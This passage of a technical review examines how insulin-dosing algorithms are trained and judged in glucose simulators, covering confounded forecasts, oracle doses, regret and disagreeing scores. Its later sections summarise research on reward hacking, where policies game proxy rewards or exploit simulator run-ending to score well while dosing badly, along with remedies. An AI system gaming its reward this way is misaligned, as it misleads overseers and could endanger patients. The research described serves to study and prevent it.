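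The two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded decisions did best with the original decision times, clearly outperforming the simulated clinician. Their scores fell with two-hour blocks and further with four-hour blocks. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. The algorithm that copied the recorded decisions did worst on the averaged data, and nearly all its runs ended early with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL.

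Frost and colleagues also ran fitted Q-evaluation, the usual check on recorded data, which trains a model on the dataset to estimate the total reward a policy would earn. The estimates were about right for policies trained on the original data. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour blocks, they were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual results in the simulator. The check used data with the same distortion as the training data, so doses that looked good in one also looked good in the other. A hospital with only its own records would have had no simulator results to show that the estimates were too high.

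The damage may differ in size in real hospitals. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas staff check on a patient sooner when they are worried. The longest gap between decisions was two hours, so a four-hour block always mixed several decisions, which would happen less in a ward where staff change doses less often. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator may be unusually sensitive to lost information because it has only a few measurements per patient.

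### Why failing counts for more than passing

Failure in a simulator is strong evidence against a method because the simulated world is simpler than the real one. Every dose is recorded, nobody falls ill, and insulin always lowers glucose because the equations require it. If a program trained on simulated data gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong, more of the same kind of data from real patients is unlikely to correct it, since real records have the same confounding and also have missing entries. The results from the 18 real people are consistent with this.

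The evidence applies to the method as the researchers trained it. Namazi and Shakeri note that their results don't show that any particular design can't learn the right effect. A GRU trained on records with deliberately varied doses might learn it.

Passing a simulator test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the treatment effect used to check the forecast is true only in the model. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues built a forecasting program that is much less likely to get treatment effects wrong. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they add a penalty during training if the forecast responds to insulin in the wrong direction. They also penalize wrong-direction responses to carbohydrate, and responses to either that fall outside a plausible range. The range excludes zero, so a program that ignores insulin, as DLinear does, is also penalized. On simulated UVA/Padova patients, their program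 gave the best balance between ordinary accuracy and correct responses to changed treatment.

This shows that a program can learn the right direction of an effect from confounded records if researchers build that knowledge in, but not that it learns the right size of the effect for a real person. If a real person's glucose falls further per unit of insulin than the matching virtual patient's, the program could recommend an overdose and still pass every test on that virtual patient, because the error is in the simulator. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues argue that, with so many unmeasured influences on glucose, researchers can defend claims about the direction, plausible size and ranking of effects better than claims about exact glucose curves.

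The review *Diabetes Technology* gives simulation a similarly limited role, which is to test extreme situations and "rule out inefficient scenarios". A dosing program's success in UVA/Padova would be somewhat more convincing if it also passed in a second simulator with different equations, because a program that had only fitted the quirks of UVA/Padova would probably do worse there.

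## How is the best possible dose worked out in a simulator?

A researcher can replay one evening in a simulator with 6, 7 or 8 units of insulin and compare the results to find the best dose. The answer depends on which doses are tried, how the score weighs high and low glucose, and how many hours it covers. It also depends on how much information is used to choose the dose. A computer given full information about a virtual patient can find doses that a real controller would choose only by luck.

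### What a controller can observe

Researchers usually describe glucose control as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

- The hidden state is everything happening in the virtual body at one moment. In the version that Fox and colleagues used, it consists of 13 numbers, including the insulin under the skin and the food in the stomach.
- The observation is the information that reaches the controller. Fox's controller received four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, or 96 numbers.
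- The action is the dose.
- The cost is a score for the glucose that follows, such as the risk index.

"Markov" means that the next hidden state depends only on the current one, the dose and any food. Sarkar lists insulin in the blood, glucose absorption from the gut and the liver's glucose release among the quantities that a controller can't observe. The controller has to infer them from past readings. For example, a person with a reading of 180 mg/dL needs insulin if a large meal is still in the gut, but not if 4 units of insulin are still under the skin.

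Some tests remove part of this difficulty. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) lists unexpected food, the long action of insulin and sensor noise as reasons the state is hidden, but its experiments set the sensor reading equal to the true blood glucose. The best possible score in such a test is better than a controller could reach with a real sensor.

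In theory, a controller can work with a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this converts the problem into one with a fully known state, because the belief replaces the hidden state and the controller always has its own belief. But a belief over 13 continuous quantities is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers usually give a neural network the recent history instead.

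### Two kinds of optimum

Let J(a, s) be the cost of dose a in situation s, where s covers the hidden state, the patient's parameters and the meals still to come. There are two ways to define the best achievable cost:

known-state optimum = average over s of [lowest J(a, s) over all doses a]

observation-limited optimum = lowest value over all doses a of [average of J(a, s) over s]

The averages cover every situation that fits the controller's observations. Suppose glucose is rising and the person has eaten either 30 g or 70 g of carbohydrate, with equal probability. The risk scores in this table are invented:

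| Dose (units) | Risk after 30 g | Risk after 70 g | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 22 | 3 | 12.5 |

Someone who knew the size of the meal would give 3 units after 30 g and 7 units after 70 g, for an average risk of 2.5, which is the known-state optimum. Without that information, the best choice is 4 units, with an average risk of 6.5, which is the observation-limited optimum. A meal announcement could close this 4-point gap, but a better dosing algorithm could not. A controller that gives 5 units has an average risk of 7.5, which is 5 points worse than the known-state optimum, but only 1 of those points is avoidable error.

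Fox and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They trained one version of their controller on the 13 hidden numbers, which real patients' devices could never supply, and it reached a median risk of 3.58 on Magni's score. The version with only sensor and insulin history reached 6.50, and a version that also had automatic boluses for announced meals reached 4.24. The paper's abstract gives the 4.24 figure without mentioning that meals were announced. Announcing meals closed roughly three-quarters of the gap, so the version with only sensor and insulin history probably did worse mainly because it lacked information about food.

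Fox's team calls the hidden-state version an "oracle" and its score a "pseudo-upper bound". The score isn't a true upper bound because the hidden state doesn't include meals the person hasn't eaten yet, and reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "oracle" even more loosely, for the ordinary basal-bolus formula, which stands in for human feedback. Strictly, an oracle tries every candidate dose in the simulator and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

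### The basal rate

The best basal rate needs no search. If a fasting patient's glucose is steady, every rate of change in the model is zero, and the glucose that the liver releases equals the glucose that the body uses:

kp1 − kp2 × Gpb − kp3 × Ib = Uii + Vm0 × Gtb/(Km0 + Gtb)

Gpb and Gtb are the resting amounts of glucose in the model's two compartments, and the only unknown is Ib, the insulin concentration that keeps them steady. Multiplying Ib by the volume in which insulin spreads gives Ipb, the amount of insulin in the blood. The insulin equations then give the pump rate:

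IIRb = Ipb × [m2 + m4 − m1 × m2/(m1 + m3)]

The term in brackets is the fraction of the insulin in the blood that the body destroys each minute. It includes the insulin that moves into the liver, minus the part that returns to the blood. The formula doesn't include the absorption rates under the skin because, in a steady state, insulin leaves the skin as fast as the pump delivers it.

This answer is exact for the chosen glucose level, but that level may not have the lowest risk. Dalla Man and colleagues drew each patient's resting glucose at random, and the highest value among the 100 virtual adults was 137.8 mg/dL. On the "optimal" basal rate, that patient would have a risk score of about 1.4 all night, and slightly more insulin would bring it closer to zero.

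The calculation also assumes that nothing changes overnight. In *Towards a Run-to-Run Adaptive Artificial Pancreas*, Toffanin, Visentin and colleagues based their model of the dawn phenomenon on measurements in which glucose rose by almost 30 mg/dL between 3 and 7 a.m. No constant basal rate can keep glucose flat when this happens, so the best basal insulin is a schedule of rates that vary overnight.

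### The carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor

For a meal, the computer has to search. To find a virtual patient's carbohydrate ratio in S2013, Dalla Man and colleagues start the patient at the resting level, give 50 g of carbohydrate and look for a bolus that meets three conditions:

1. Three hours after the meal, glucose is between 85% and 110% of the resting level.
2. Glucose never falls to 90 mg/dL or below.
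3. The peak is 40 to 80 mg/dL above the resting level.

The ratio is 50 divided by that bolus, or 15.9 g per unit for the average adult's bolus of 3.1 units.

More than one bolus can meet these conditions. With a resting level of 120 mg/dL, the first condition allows a range of 30 mg/dL. If a unit lowers glucose by about 40 mg/dL, two boluses that differ by as much as 0.75 units could both pass. If 3.1 units is the middle of that 0.75-unit range, the ratio could be anywhere from about 14 to 18 g per unit. The third condition rejects any bolus that keeps the peak less than 40 mg/dL above the resting level, however safe the curve. The developers wanted to imitate how doctors set the ratio, so the result is an acceptable bolus rather than the one with the lowest risk.

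The ratio also comes from a single meal size at a single time. Toffanin and colleagues repeated the search for breakfast (40 g), lunch (80 g) and dinner (60 g), so each of their virtual patients has three ratios.

The correction factor doesn't come from a simulated dose at all. S2013 uses a clinical rule of thumb:

CF = 1700/total daily insulin

The average virtual adult weighs 69.7 kg and uses 0.61 units of insulin per kilogram a day, or 42.5 units in total. The correction factor is then 1700/42.5, or 40 mg/dL per unit.

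To calculate total daily insulin, the developers assumed that adults eat 180 g of carbohydrate a day. At 15.9 g per unit, that takes about 11 units of bolus insulin and leaves about 31 units of basal. If the same adult ate 250 g, the total would be about 47 units and the correction factor would fall to 36, although the person's response to insulin would not change. A researcher could find the true effect of a unit of insulin in the simulator by giving one extra unit and measuring the fall in glucose.

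Many studies use these two numbers in a conventional dosing formula and compare AI controllers with it. This gives the formula an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic, because its carbohydrate ratio comes from simulating the same patient. In *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning* (2021), the formula kept virtual patients' glucose in range more than 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this result partly to the simulator's dynamics and warn readers not to over-emphasise it.

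The same formula can do badly when glucose starts high. In a doctoral thesis, Noaro gave 100 virtual adults meals of 10 to 150 g and followed them for six hours, with exact carbohydrate counts and no sensor error. When glucose was rising from 120 mg/dL before the meal, the median time below 70 mg/dL was zero. When it started at 200 mg/dL, the median was about 35% if glucose was rising and 37% if it was falling. The lows became more common as the formula's correction grew, so the correction factor was probably too small for these virtual adults, which made the correction doses too large. Insulin left over from setting up the starting conditions may also have contributed.

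Noaro also tested seven published ways of adjusting the formula for the direction glucose is moving. When glucose was falling, all seven lowered the median risk. When it was rising from 120 mg/dL or more, the unadjusted formula had a lower median risk than all seven. None of these rules was best in every situation, so none is optimal.

Logé, Le Pennec and Amadou-Boubacar (*Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) point out that nobody had proved the standard formula optimal in any sense. Using simulated data, their program found a fairly different rule that could avoid episodes of low glucose. They call this rule optimal, but a learning program can only show that it is the best rule found.

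### Trying every dose on a menu

The simplest way to find the best single dose is to try every dose on a list. The researcher replays the same hours once for each dose, scores the risk of each glucose curve, and keeps the dose with the lowest risk. This is certain to find the best dose on the list, but a better one may lie between two entries or above the largest.

The method works for one decision but not for four hours of decisions, because choosing among 14 doses every five minutes gives 14^48, or about 10^55, possible plans. Researchers therefore restrict the plans. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues, 2020) considers only six, each with one bolus now and none for the next four hours. The boluses range from zero to 80 times the amount of basal insulin the patient gets in one step.

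Their controller had no access to the simulator's equations, so it forecast the result of each plan with five neural networks and averaged the five risk scores. If one network forecasts 60 mg/dL and another 180, the average forecast is 120, which has a risk score of about 0.1, but the average of the two risk scores (13.6 and 7.7) is 10.6. Averaging the risks instead of the glucose forecasts therefore steers the controller away from doses whose effect is uncertain, and the observation-limited optimum works the same way.

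Choosing the best dose from a menu depends on accurate forecasts of what each dose will do. The researchers tested the controller on nine virtual people and measured how often glucose stayed between 20 and 600 mg/dL for a full simulated day. For one child, this happened on every day with the controller but on only 30% of days with the conventional formula. For one adolescent, it happened on 67% of days with the formula and never with the controller.

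### Planning a whole sequence of doses

Optimal control looks for the best sequence of doses rather than the best single dose. With a perfect model and known meals, the computer starts from a trial sequence and calculates how the total penalty would change if each dose were slightly larger or smaller. It then adjusts all the doses to reduce the penalty, and repeats until no small change helps.

If the model is linear and the cost function is convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), the search finds the true optimum. The UVA/Padova equations are not linear, because tissue uptake saturates and the stomach's emptying rate changes during a meal. The Kovatchev risk index is convex only up to about 310 mg/dL. The search can therefore stop at a dose sequence that is better than all similar sequences but worse than a very different one. Researchers often start the search from several different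 sequences, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Dynamic programming gives a stronger guarantee. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the lowest total cost that is possible from there on:

V(s) = lowest value over all doses a of [c(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here c is the immediate cost, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that dose a leads from state s to state s′, and γ gives later costs less weight. The computer recalculates V for every state until the values stop changing. The optimal policy is to give the dose with the lowest value in each state.

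The best dose is hard to compute because the simulator has so many possible states. Dividing each of the 13 hidden quantities into only ten levels gives ten trillion. Shifrin and Siegelmann (2017), in *Insulin Regimen ML-based control for T2DM patients*, avoided this problem by using a limited number of glucose states to describe people with type 2 diabetes. They estimated the probabilities of moving between the states and solved for the best treatment. The solution is optimal for that simplified patient, but a state defined only by glucose leaves out insulin on board unless the researcher adds it. Without it, the policy would have to treat two people at 180 mg/dL alike even if one had just taken a large bolus.

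Another approach improves the treatment from day to day instead of calculating the optimum. Toffanin and colleagues adjusted a model predictive controller's settings using only sensor data. If a virtual patient spent any of the night below 70 mg/dL, the method lowered the basal rate. Otherwise, it adjusted the rate according to the time above 180 mg/dL and how far the average was from a target of 115. Similar rules adjusted the three carbohydrate ratios. The patients started with ratios up to 20% wrong, and their insulin sensitivity varied by up to 30%. After eight weeks, their time in range was about 11% higher than with the same controller unadjusted. A real device would have all the information the method uses, but the method aims for set targets and doesn't prove that its settings are the best possible.

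| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Basal rate from the steady state | The exact rate that holds a chosen fasting glucose, if nothing disturbs it |
| S2013 search for a 50 g bolus | A bolus within set limits, but not the one with the lowest risk |
| Trying every dose on a menu | The best dose on the menu for that patient, score and period |
| Optimal control | The true optimum for a linear model and a convex cost, otherwise the best sequence found |
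| Dynamic programming | The best policy for the simplified model |
| Reinforcement learning | The best policy found |

### Best doses as training data

Once a simulator has found the best dose in thousands of situations, researchers can train a program to predict it from information a real patient would have. *A Neural-Network-Based Approach to Personalize Insulin Bolus Calculation Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (2018) did this with 100 virtual adults eating single meals, without sensor noise.

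The network described in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues, 2020) receives ten inputs, including current glucose, its rate of change, insulin on board, the carbohydrate ratio and the size of the meal. It outputs a number, X, which the dosing formula adds to the current glucose reading. For a person with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an X of +50 adds one unit to the dose. In the training data, X was the value that gave the best glucose control after the meal.

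The network lowered the average risk index by 0.37 compared with the standard formula, and by 0.20 compared with the best of the simpler adjustments tested. Both reductions were statistically significant but small, and the simulations included no errors in the carbohydrate count.

Learning from known-state answers is also a problem when two virtual patients have the same ten inputs but need different doses. Cappon's team judged its candidate networks by squared error, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the correct answers. In the example with the unknown meal, the best doses are 3 and 7 units, so a network that predicts doses this way would learn to give 5. But 4 units has a lower average risk, because too much insulin does more harm than too little. Training the network directly on the risk would avoid this.

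Researchers have since used simpler models and real data. Noaro, Cappon and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learning Based Model to Improve Insulin Bolus Calculation*, developed four candidate formulas with linear regression and tested them in the simulator. Cappon, Sparacino and Facchinetti (2025), in *Development of Insulin Bolus Calculators in Type 1 Diabetes*, then tested a published formula of this kind on digital twins of 30 people in daily life. The formula kept the twins in range 75.6% of the time, and a new model trained on the twins reached 80.6%. Because the new model was both trained and tested on the twins, an error in how they respond to insulin would affect both steps.

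The simulator's own boluses also appear in data for forecasting programs. *Prediction of Glucose Concentration in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* used them for ten virtual children who ate five meals a day. In such data, insulin always comes with food, which can cause the forecasting errors described earlier.

### An oracle's choice and the regret of missing it

Namazi and Shakeri used a menu search to test whether glucose forecasts are good enough for choosing insulin doses. They reused the 80 four-hour episodes and the changed insulin plans described earlier, and added the original plan to each menu, giving nine basal options and fourteen bolus options.

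The cost J(a) of each option is the average risk index of the 48 simulated glucose values over the four hours. The oracle picks the option a* with the lowest cost. A forecasting program picks the option â with the lowest predicted cost, and its regret is the extra cost in the simulator:

regret = J(â) − J(a*)

A regret of 3 is roughly the difference between four hours at 170 mg/dL and four hours at 150 mg/dL. The match rate is the share of episodes in which a program picks the same option as the oracle.

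| | Basal match | Basal regret | Bolus match | Bolus regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single constant | 47.5% | 0.79 | 47.5% | 1.15 |
| Simulated Control-IQ | 7.5% | 3.04 | 3.75% | 3.90 |
| DLinear | 7.5% | 5.03 | 6.25% | 3.90 |
| Forecaster with the highest match rate | 11.25% | 4.72 | 31.25% | 1.72 |

The best single constant is one option applied to all 80 episodes. For basal insulin, every forecaster had higher regret than Control-IQ's original plan, so following any of them would have been worse than keeping that plan. This fits their tendency to predict that basal insulin raises glucose.

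The match rate can be misleading. DLinear's forecasts don't respond to insulin, so every option scores the same and a tie-breaking rule picks the smallest. For boluses, the smallest option is no added insulin, which is also what Control-IQ's plan delivers. Both therefore have a regret of 3.90, but their match rates differ because the menu lists "no added bolus" and "original plan" as separate options. The oracle chose one of them in five episodes and the other in three, so Control-IQ actually delivered the oracle's bolus in 8 of 80 episodes, or 10%.

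The constant's success is the strangest result, since a rule that ignores the patient, the meal and the current glucose came much closer to the oracle than a commercial control algorithm did. This happened because the oracle often chose the largest dose available. It picked the largest basal option in 38 of the 80 episodes (47.5%) and the largest bolus in 38. The best constants must therefore have been four times the basal rate and an extra bolus of three times the average. Because the oracle chose the largest option so often, the best dose under that score may be larger than any the simulator offered.

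Namazi and Shakeri caution that they chose the constant after seeing the test results, which makes it look better than it would on new episodes. They also note that the oracle has advantages no real controller has, because its simulations include future meals and every candidate dose. They say the results are not dosing recommendations or evidence that Control-IQ gives real patients too little insulin.

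Missing information can't explain most of Control-IQ's regret, though, because the constant uses no information about the episode and its basal regret is still 2.25 points lower. Choosing the best of nine options on the test data could produce a small advantage by luck, but hardly one that large. Either Control-IQ was giving far too little insulin in these simulations, or the score leaves out some of the harm that large doses do.

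To measure avoidable error properly, a researcher would need the observation-limited optimum, which is the best dose given only what the controller can observe. They could estimate it by collecting many simulated episodes with nearly the same recent readings but different patients and upcoming meals, running each dose in all of them, and picking the dose with the lowest average penalty. Namazi and Shakeri didn't calculate this optimum, so their regret figures combine avoidable error with error caused by not knowing what comes next.

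### What happens after the last scored minute

The researchers suggest that the four-hour limit may favour large doses, because the score ignores any low glucose that comes later. Two invented doses show how this could happen:

| | Average risk, hours 0–4 | Average risk, hours 4–8 | Average risk, all 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dose B | 2.5 | 9.0 | 5.75 |

Over four hours, dose B is better, and a controller that gives dose A has a regret of 0.5. Over eight hours, dose A is better, and dose B, which the oracle chose for the four-hour period, has a regret of 2.75.

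The amounts of insulin on the menu make this a serious concern. The average S2013 adult needs about 1.3 units of basal insulin an hour, so four times that rate adds about 16 units over four hours. For one of their forecasters, Namazi and Shakeri estimate the fraction of a dose still on board a minutes after delivery as

(1 + a/100) × e^(−a/100)

By this formula, 31% of a bolus is still on board after four hours. For extra basal insulin spread over the four hours, the average is 67%, because much of it went in recently. About 10 of the 16 extra units would therefore not yet have acted when scoring stops. At 40 mg/dL per unit, they could lower glucose by another 400 mg/dL, far more than anyone can lose safely.

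Limiting the available doses doesn't remove the problem. When the researchers allowed at most twice the original basal rate, Control-IQ's regret fell from 3.04 to 1.55, but the best constant's regret fell to 0.22 and its match rate rose to 75%. Even doubling the rate adds about 5 units over the four hours, and about 3.5 of those would still be active at the end.

The obvious fix is to score a longer period. Noaro scored the six hours after each meal, which covers most of the action of a rapid-acting bolus. Researchers can also add a penalty for the insulin still on board when scoring stops, but they have to choose its size. Dynamic programming has no such cut-off, because V(s′) already includes the score for everything that follows. Reinforcement learning does something similar, though Fox and colleagues reduced the weight by 1% at each successive step, so a low eight hours after a dose still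 counted at 38% of its full weight.

Longer scoring periods also make the best dose harder to determine. With a fixed insulin plan like those in Namazi and Shakeri's replays, an eight-hour score would penalize a large dose for low blood glucose that a working controller could partly prevent by cutting the basal rate. If a controller takes over after four hours instead, the best dose depends on the controller, because a larger dose is safer with one that reacts quickly.

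## Can a system score well without dosing well?

The best dose in a simulator is best only under the score the researcher chose, and common scores can rank the same two glucose curves in opposite orders. Training also pushes learned policies towards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the score or the simulator.

### Two curves that both score 75

Li and colleagues score the controllers in DiabAgent with a version of COGI, an index that combines time in range, low glucose and variability:

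COGI = 0.50 × T + 0.35 × H + 0.15 × V

T is the percentage of time between 4 and 8 mmol/L, or about 72 to 144 mg/dL. H is 100 × (1 − B/15), where B is the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL. V is 100 × (108 − SD)/90, where SD is the standard deviation of glucose in mg/dL. H and V can't go below 0 or above 100.

Suppose two patients' glucose levels both have a standard deviation of 36 mg/dL. Patient A spends 70% of the time in the target band and 3% below 70 mg/dL, while Patient B spends 56% in the band and never goes below 70.

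A: 0.50 × 70 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 35 + 28 + 12 = 75

B: 0.50 × 56 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 28 + 35 + 12 = 75

Each day, Patient A spends about 3 hours 20 minutes more in the band and has 43 minutes of low glucose. One percentage point of time below 70 mg/dL lowers COGI by 2.3 points, which cancels out the gain from 4.7 percentage points of time in the band. Claude's lead over OpenAPS in DiabAgent is also roughly 2.3 COGI points.

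Many clinicians would probably prefer A's result for an otherwise healthy adult, because 3% is within the American Diabetes Association's limit of 4%. B's result is safer for someone who no longer feels the symptoms of low glucose. A clinician would also want to know how low A's glucose went and whether A was asleep, but COGI doesn't include either.

Other scores differ between the two patients. The table uses simple glucose values that fit the two descriptions. Patient A spends 70% of the time at 120 mg/dL, 27% at 195 and 3% at 60. Patient B spends 56% at 120 and 44% at 192.

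| Score | Patient A | Patient B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiabAgent's COGI | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 70% | 56% | A |
| Average risk index (lower is better) | 3.4 | 4.5 | A |
| Average Magni risk (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.0 | B |

The risk index and the Magni risk disagree because they weigh lows differently. A minute at 60 mg/dL counts as much as six minutes at 195 mg/dL in the Magni risk, but only as much as 1.3 minutes in the risk index. If A's lows were at 45 mg/dL instead of 60, time in range would stay the same and COGI would fall by only 0.2 points. But the Magni risk would rise from 3.5 to 4.4, and A's time below 54 mg/dL would be three times the recommended limit.

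COGI also gives odd results at the extremes. A patient whose glucose stayed at exactly 300 mg/dL for three days would score 50, with full marks for avoiding lows and for stability. Once a patient spends 15% of the time below 70 mg/dL, H is zero, so turning more high readings into low ones doesn't lower that part of the score any further. The published version of COGI uses the usual band of 70 to 180 mg/dL, so a patient who stayed at 160 would score 100 on that version and 50 on DiabAgent's.

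The choice of score also changes what a policy learns. Fox and colleagues tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target, but the Magni risk worked best and led to less hypoglycemia. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains a policy on the Magni risk and also uses it to measure reward. If a study trains and judges a policy only on the same score, its results can't reveal a fault in that score.

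### Rewarding the wrong thing on purpose

A proxy reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking happens when a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. AI safety researchers have studied reward hacking using simulated insulin dosing, where they can calculate both.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes to keep a patient's glucose risk low. This was a proxy for their true objective, the patient's expected cost for insulin and hospital visits, which they chose because a patient with little money might choose the cheapest treatment. The larger policies reduced the risk of low glucose further but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. The paper gives no figure for the increase.

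The prices used were $1,350 for an emergency visit for low glucose and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, or around 99 days' supply for the average S2013 adult. A larger policy could cost more overall only if it gave more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented.

It is debatable whether this counts as dosing badly. The larger policies protected patients better, and many patients would accept the cost. But the experiment shows that a more capable policy can do worse on an objective that its reward leaves out. Across the study's four kinds of task, reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated.

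In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles by making the patient's health risk the true objective and using a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin. They further trained a base policy that imitated a PID controller. The table gives the median score on the true objective from five training runs, in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | True health score |
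|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Proxy only | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the base policy | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for reaching different situations from the base policy | −47.6 |
| True objective | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the true score about eight times worse. If these scores are plain totals of Magni risk over the task's 5,760 five-minute steps, the proxy-trained controller's average risk was about 104 per step, the same as for a patient at a constant 590 mg/dL.

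The penalty on different doses failed because insulin errors add up. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that each dose looks normal, while glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often each policy reached each combination of situation and dose. Their method maximises

proxy score − λ × √χ², where χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q

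Here q is the share of time the base policy spends in a given combination, p is the new policy's share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base policy keeps glucose in range 90% of the time and high 10% of the time, while the new policy splits its time equally between the two. Then χ² is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1, or 1.78, mostly from the high readings, which were rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the penalty gives a lower limit on the change in the true score. The limit can be negative, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

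The −47.6 is also a best case, because the researchers picked the penalty strength using the true score, which a designer wouldn't have. Only three of the seven strengths they tried for this method beat the base policy, and the strongest did worse than no further training.

### Newer work on the same task

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used a similar glucose task with cost as the proxy. They trained a policy on the proxy, paired its runs with those of a reference policy, and had a judge choose the better run in each pair. Their program then learned a correction from these choices, added it to the proxy and repeated the process. The correction mainly lowered the reward for what happened in the rejected runs, to change the rest of the proxy as little as possible.

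The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. But the judge was simulated using the true reward with some random error, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians could give equally useful answers. On the glucose task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the true score worse again.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows its correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy. They train against the worst reward that fits that correlation. For policies that stay within situations the reference policy also reaches, they prove that

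true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's improvement on the proxy. Both P and the improvement in the true score are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. With r = 0.9, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the true score must improve by at least 0.46. If χ² is 10 instead, the lower bound is −0.41, so the policy might be harmful despite having the same proxy score.

Liu and colleagues' method gave better worst-case scores than Laidlaw's, and its true scores were competitive. The method uses a network to estimate how unusual a situation is, but on the glucose task this network found no situations that the reference policy had never reached. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may not have trained it fully or that it may miss rare events, which include the severe lows that matter most here.

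In all these studies, the researchers chose a proxy that conflicted with the true objective, and nobody would train a real controller mainly to save money on insulin. The experiments show how a policy can exploit a reward, but not how often this happens in ordinary insulin-dosing research. They also test remedies for a wrong reward inside one simulator, so they provide no evidence about errors in the simulator's physiology.

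### Exploiting the simulator

A policy can also score well by using features of the simulation that don't exist in real life. Pan and colleagues saw this in an Atari game, where some policies found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level. The game continued, and the policies collected reward for surviving without shooting.

The best-known risk in insulin dosing is that a policy drives glucose to a fatal level because ending the run avoids further penalties. Emerson and colleagues guarded against this with the same penalty of 100,000 that Fox's team used.

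The penalty for ending a run must exceed the total risk of continuing, or a controller could score better by ending it. In Fox's study, future rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, so a constant risk that lasts forever counts as 100 times the risk of one step. The highest Magni risk the simulator allows, at 10 mg/dL, is about 400. Staying there forever would add up to about 40,000, which is less than the penalty, so ending the run is always worse.

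Without the penalty, a bad policy would gain the most from ending the run early. Suppose it takes an hour to drive glucose from 70 down to 10 mg/dL, at an average risk of 150 for each of the 12 steps. That adds up to a total risk of about 1,800, the same as staying near 250 mg/dL forever. A policy that keeps glucose well controlled would gain nothing by ending the run, but an untrained policy might.

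Other studies end runs much sooner. According to *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, the original simglucose ends a run when glucose falls below 70 or rises above 350 mg/dL. The researchers lowered the upper limit to 200. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same limits, with a penalty of 100 for crossing either.

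These limits simplify the task, but a real person's glucose often goes above 200 after a meal, and the person still needs the right dose. A policy trained this way is not trained to recover from a high or a low. The run also stops before the simulator can record how long the high would have lasted, so time in range could look too good if a researcher calculates it only from the recorded readings. Neither study provides evidence that this possible error affected the results.

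The effect of regular meals is better documented. Fox's and Emerson's teams both measured better results when meals became more predictable. Learning a person's habits is useful, but it becomes dangerous when the person changes them. If a policy gives 3 units before a usual lunch and the person skips it, the insulin could lower glucose by about 120 mg/dL in the average virtual adult, and someone starting at 140 mg/dL would need sugar quickly.

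Large corrections are a more speculative risk. Namazi and Shakeri suspect that their four-hour scoring favoured the largest available doses partly because it didn't count later lows. A virtual patient who responds too weakly to insulin could also make large doses score well, even without a time cut-off. Suppose each unit lowers the virtual patient's glucose by 35 mg/dL and a real person's by 50. A 4-unit correction from 250 mg/dL would bring the virtual patient to 110 and the real person to 50. No study described here shows that a learned policy has harmed anyone this way.

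### Making scores harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is to report several measures, including some not used in training. Patients A and B, for example, have the same COGI but clearly different times below 70 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues checked that their training reward and cost agreed with time in range and the risk index. They also scaled the penalty for ending a run to the time remaining, so that the controller could not gain by ending a run early.

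Limiting each part of a reward also helps. *GUIDE* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system that recommends actions to people with type 1 diabetes, combines a glucose reward with terms for things such as the time since the last meal, and sets upper and lower limits on each extra term to prevent exploitation. Without an upper limit, a policy could earn enough reward from waiting between meals to make up for poor glucose control.

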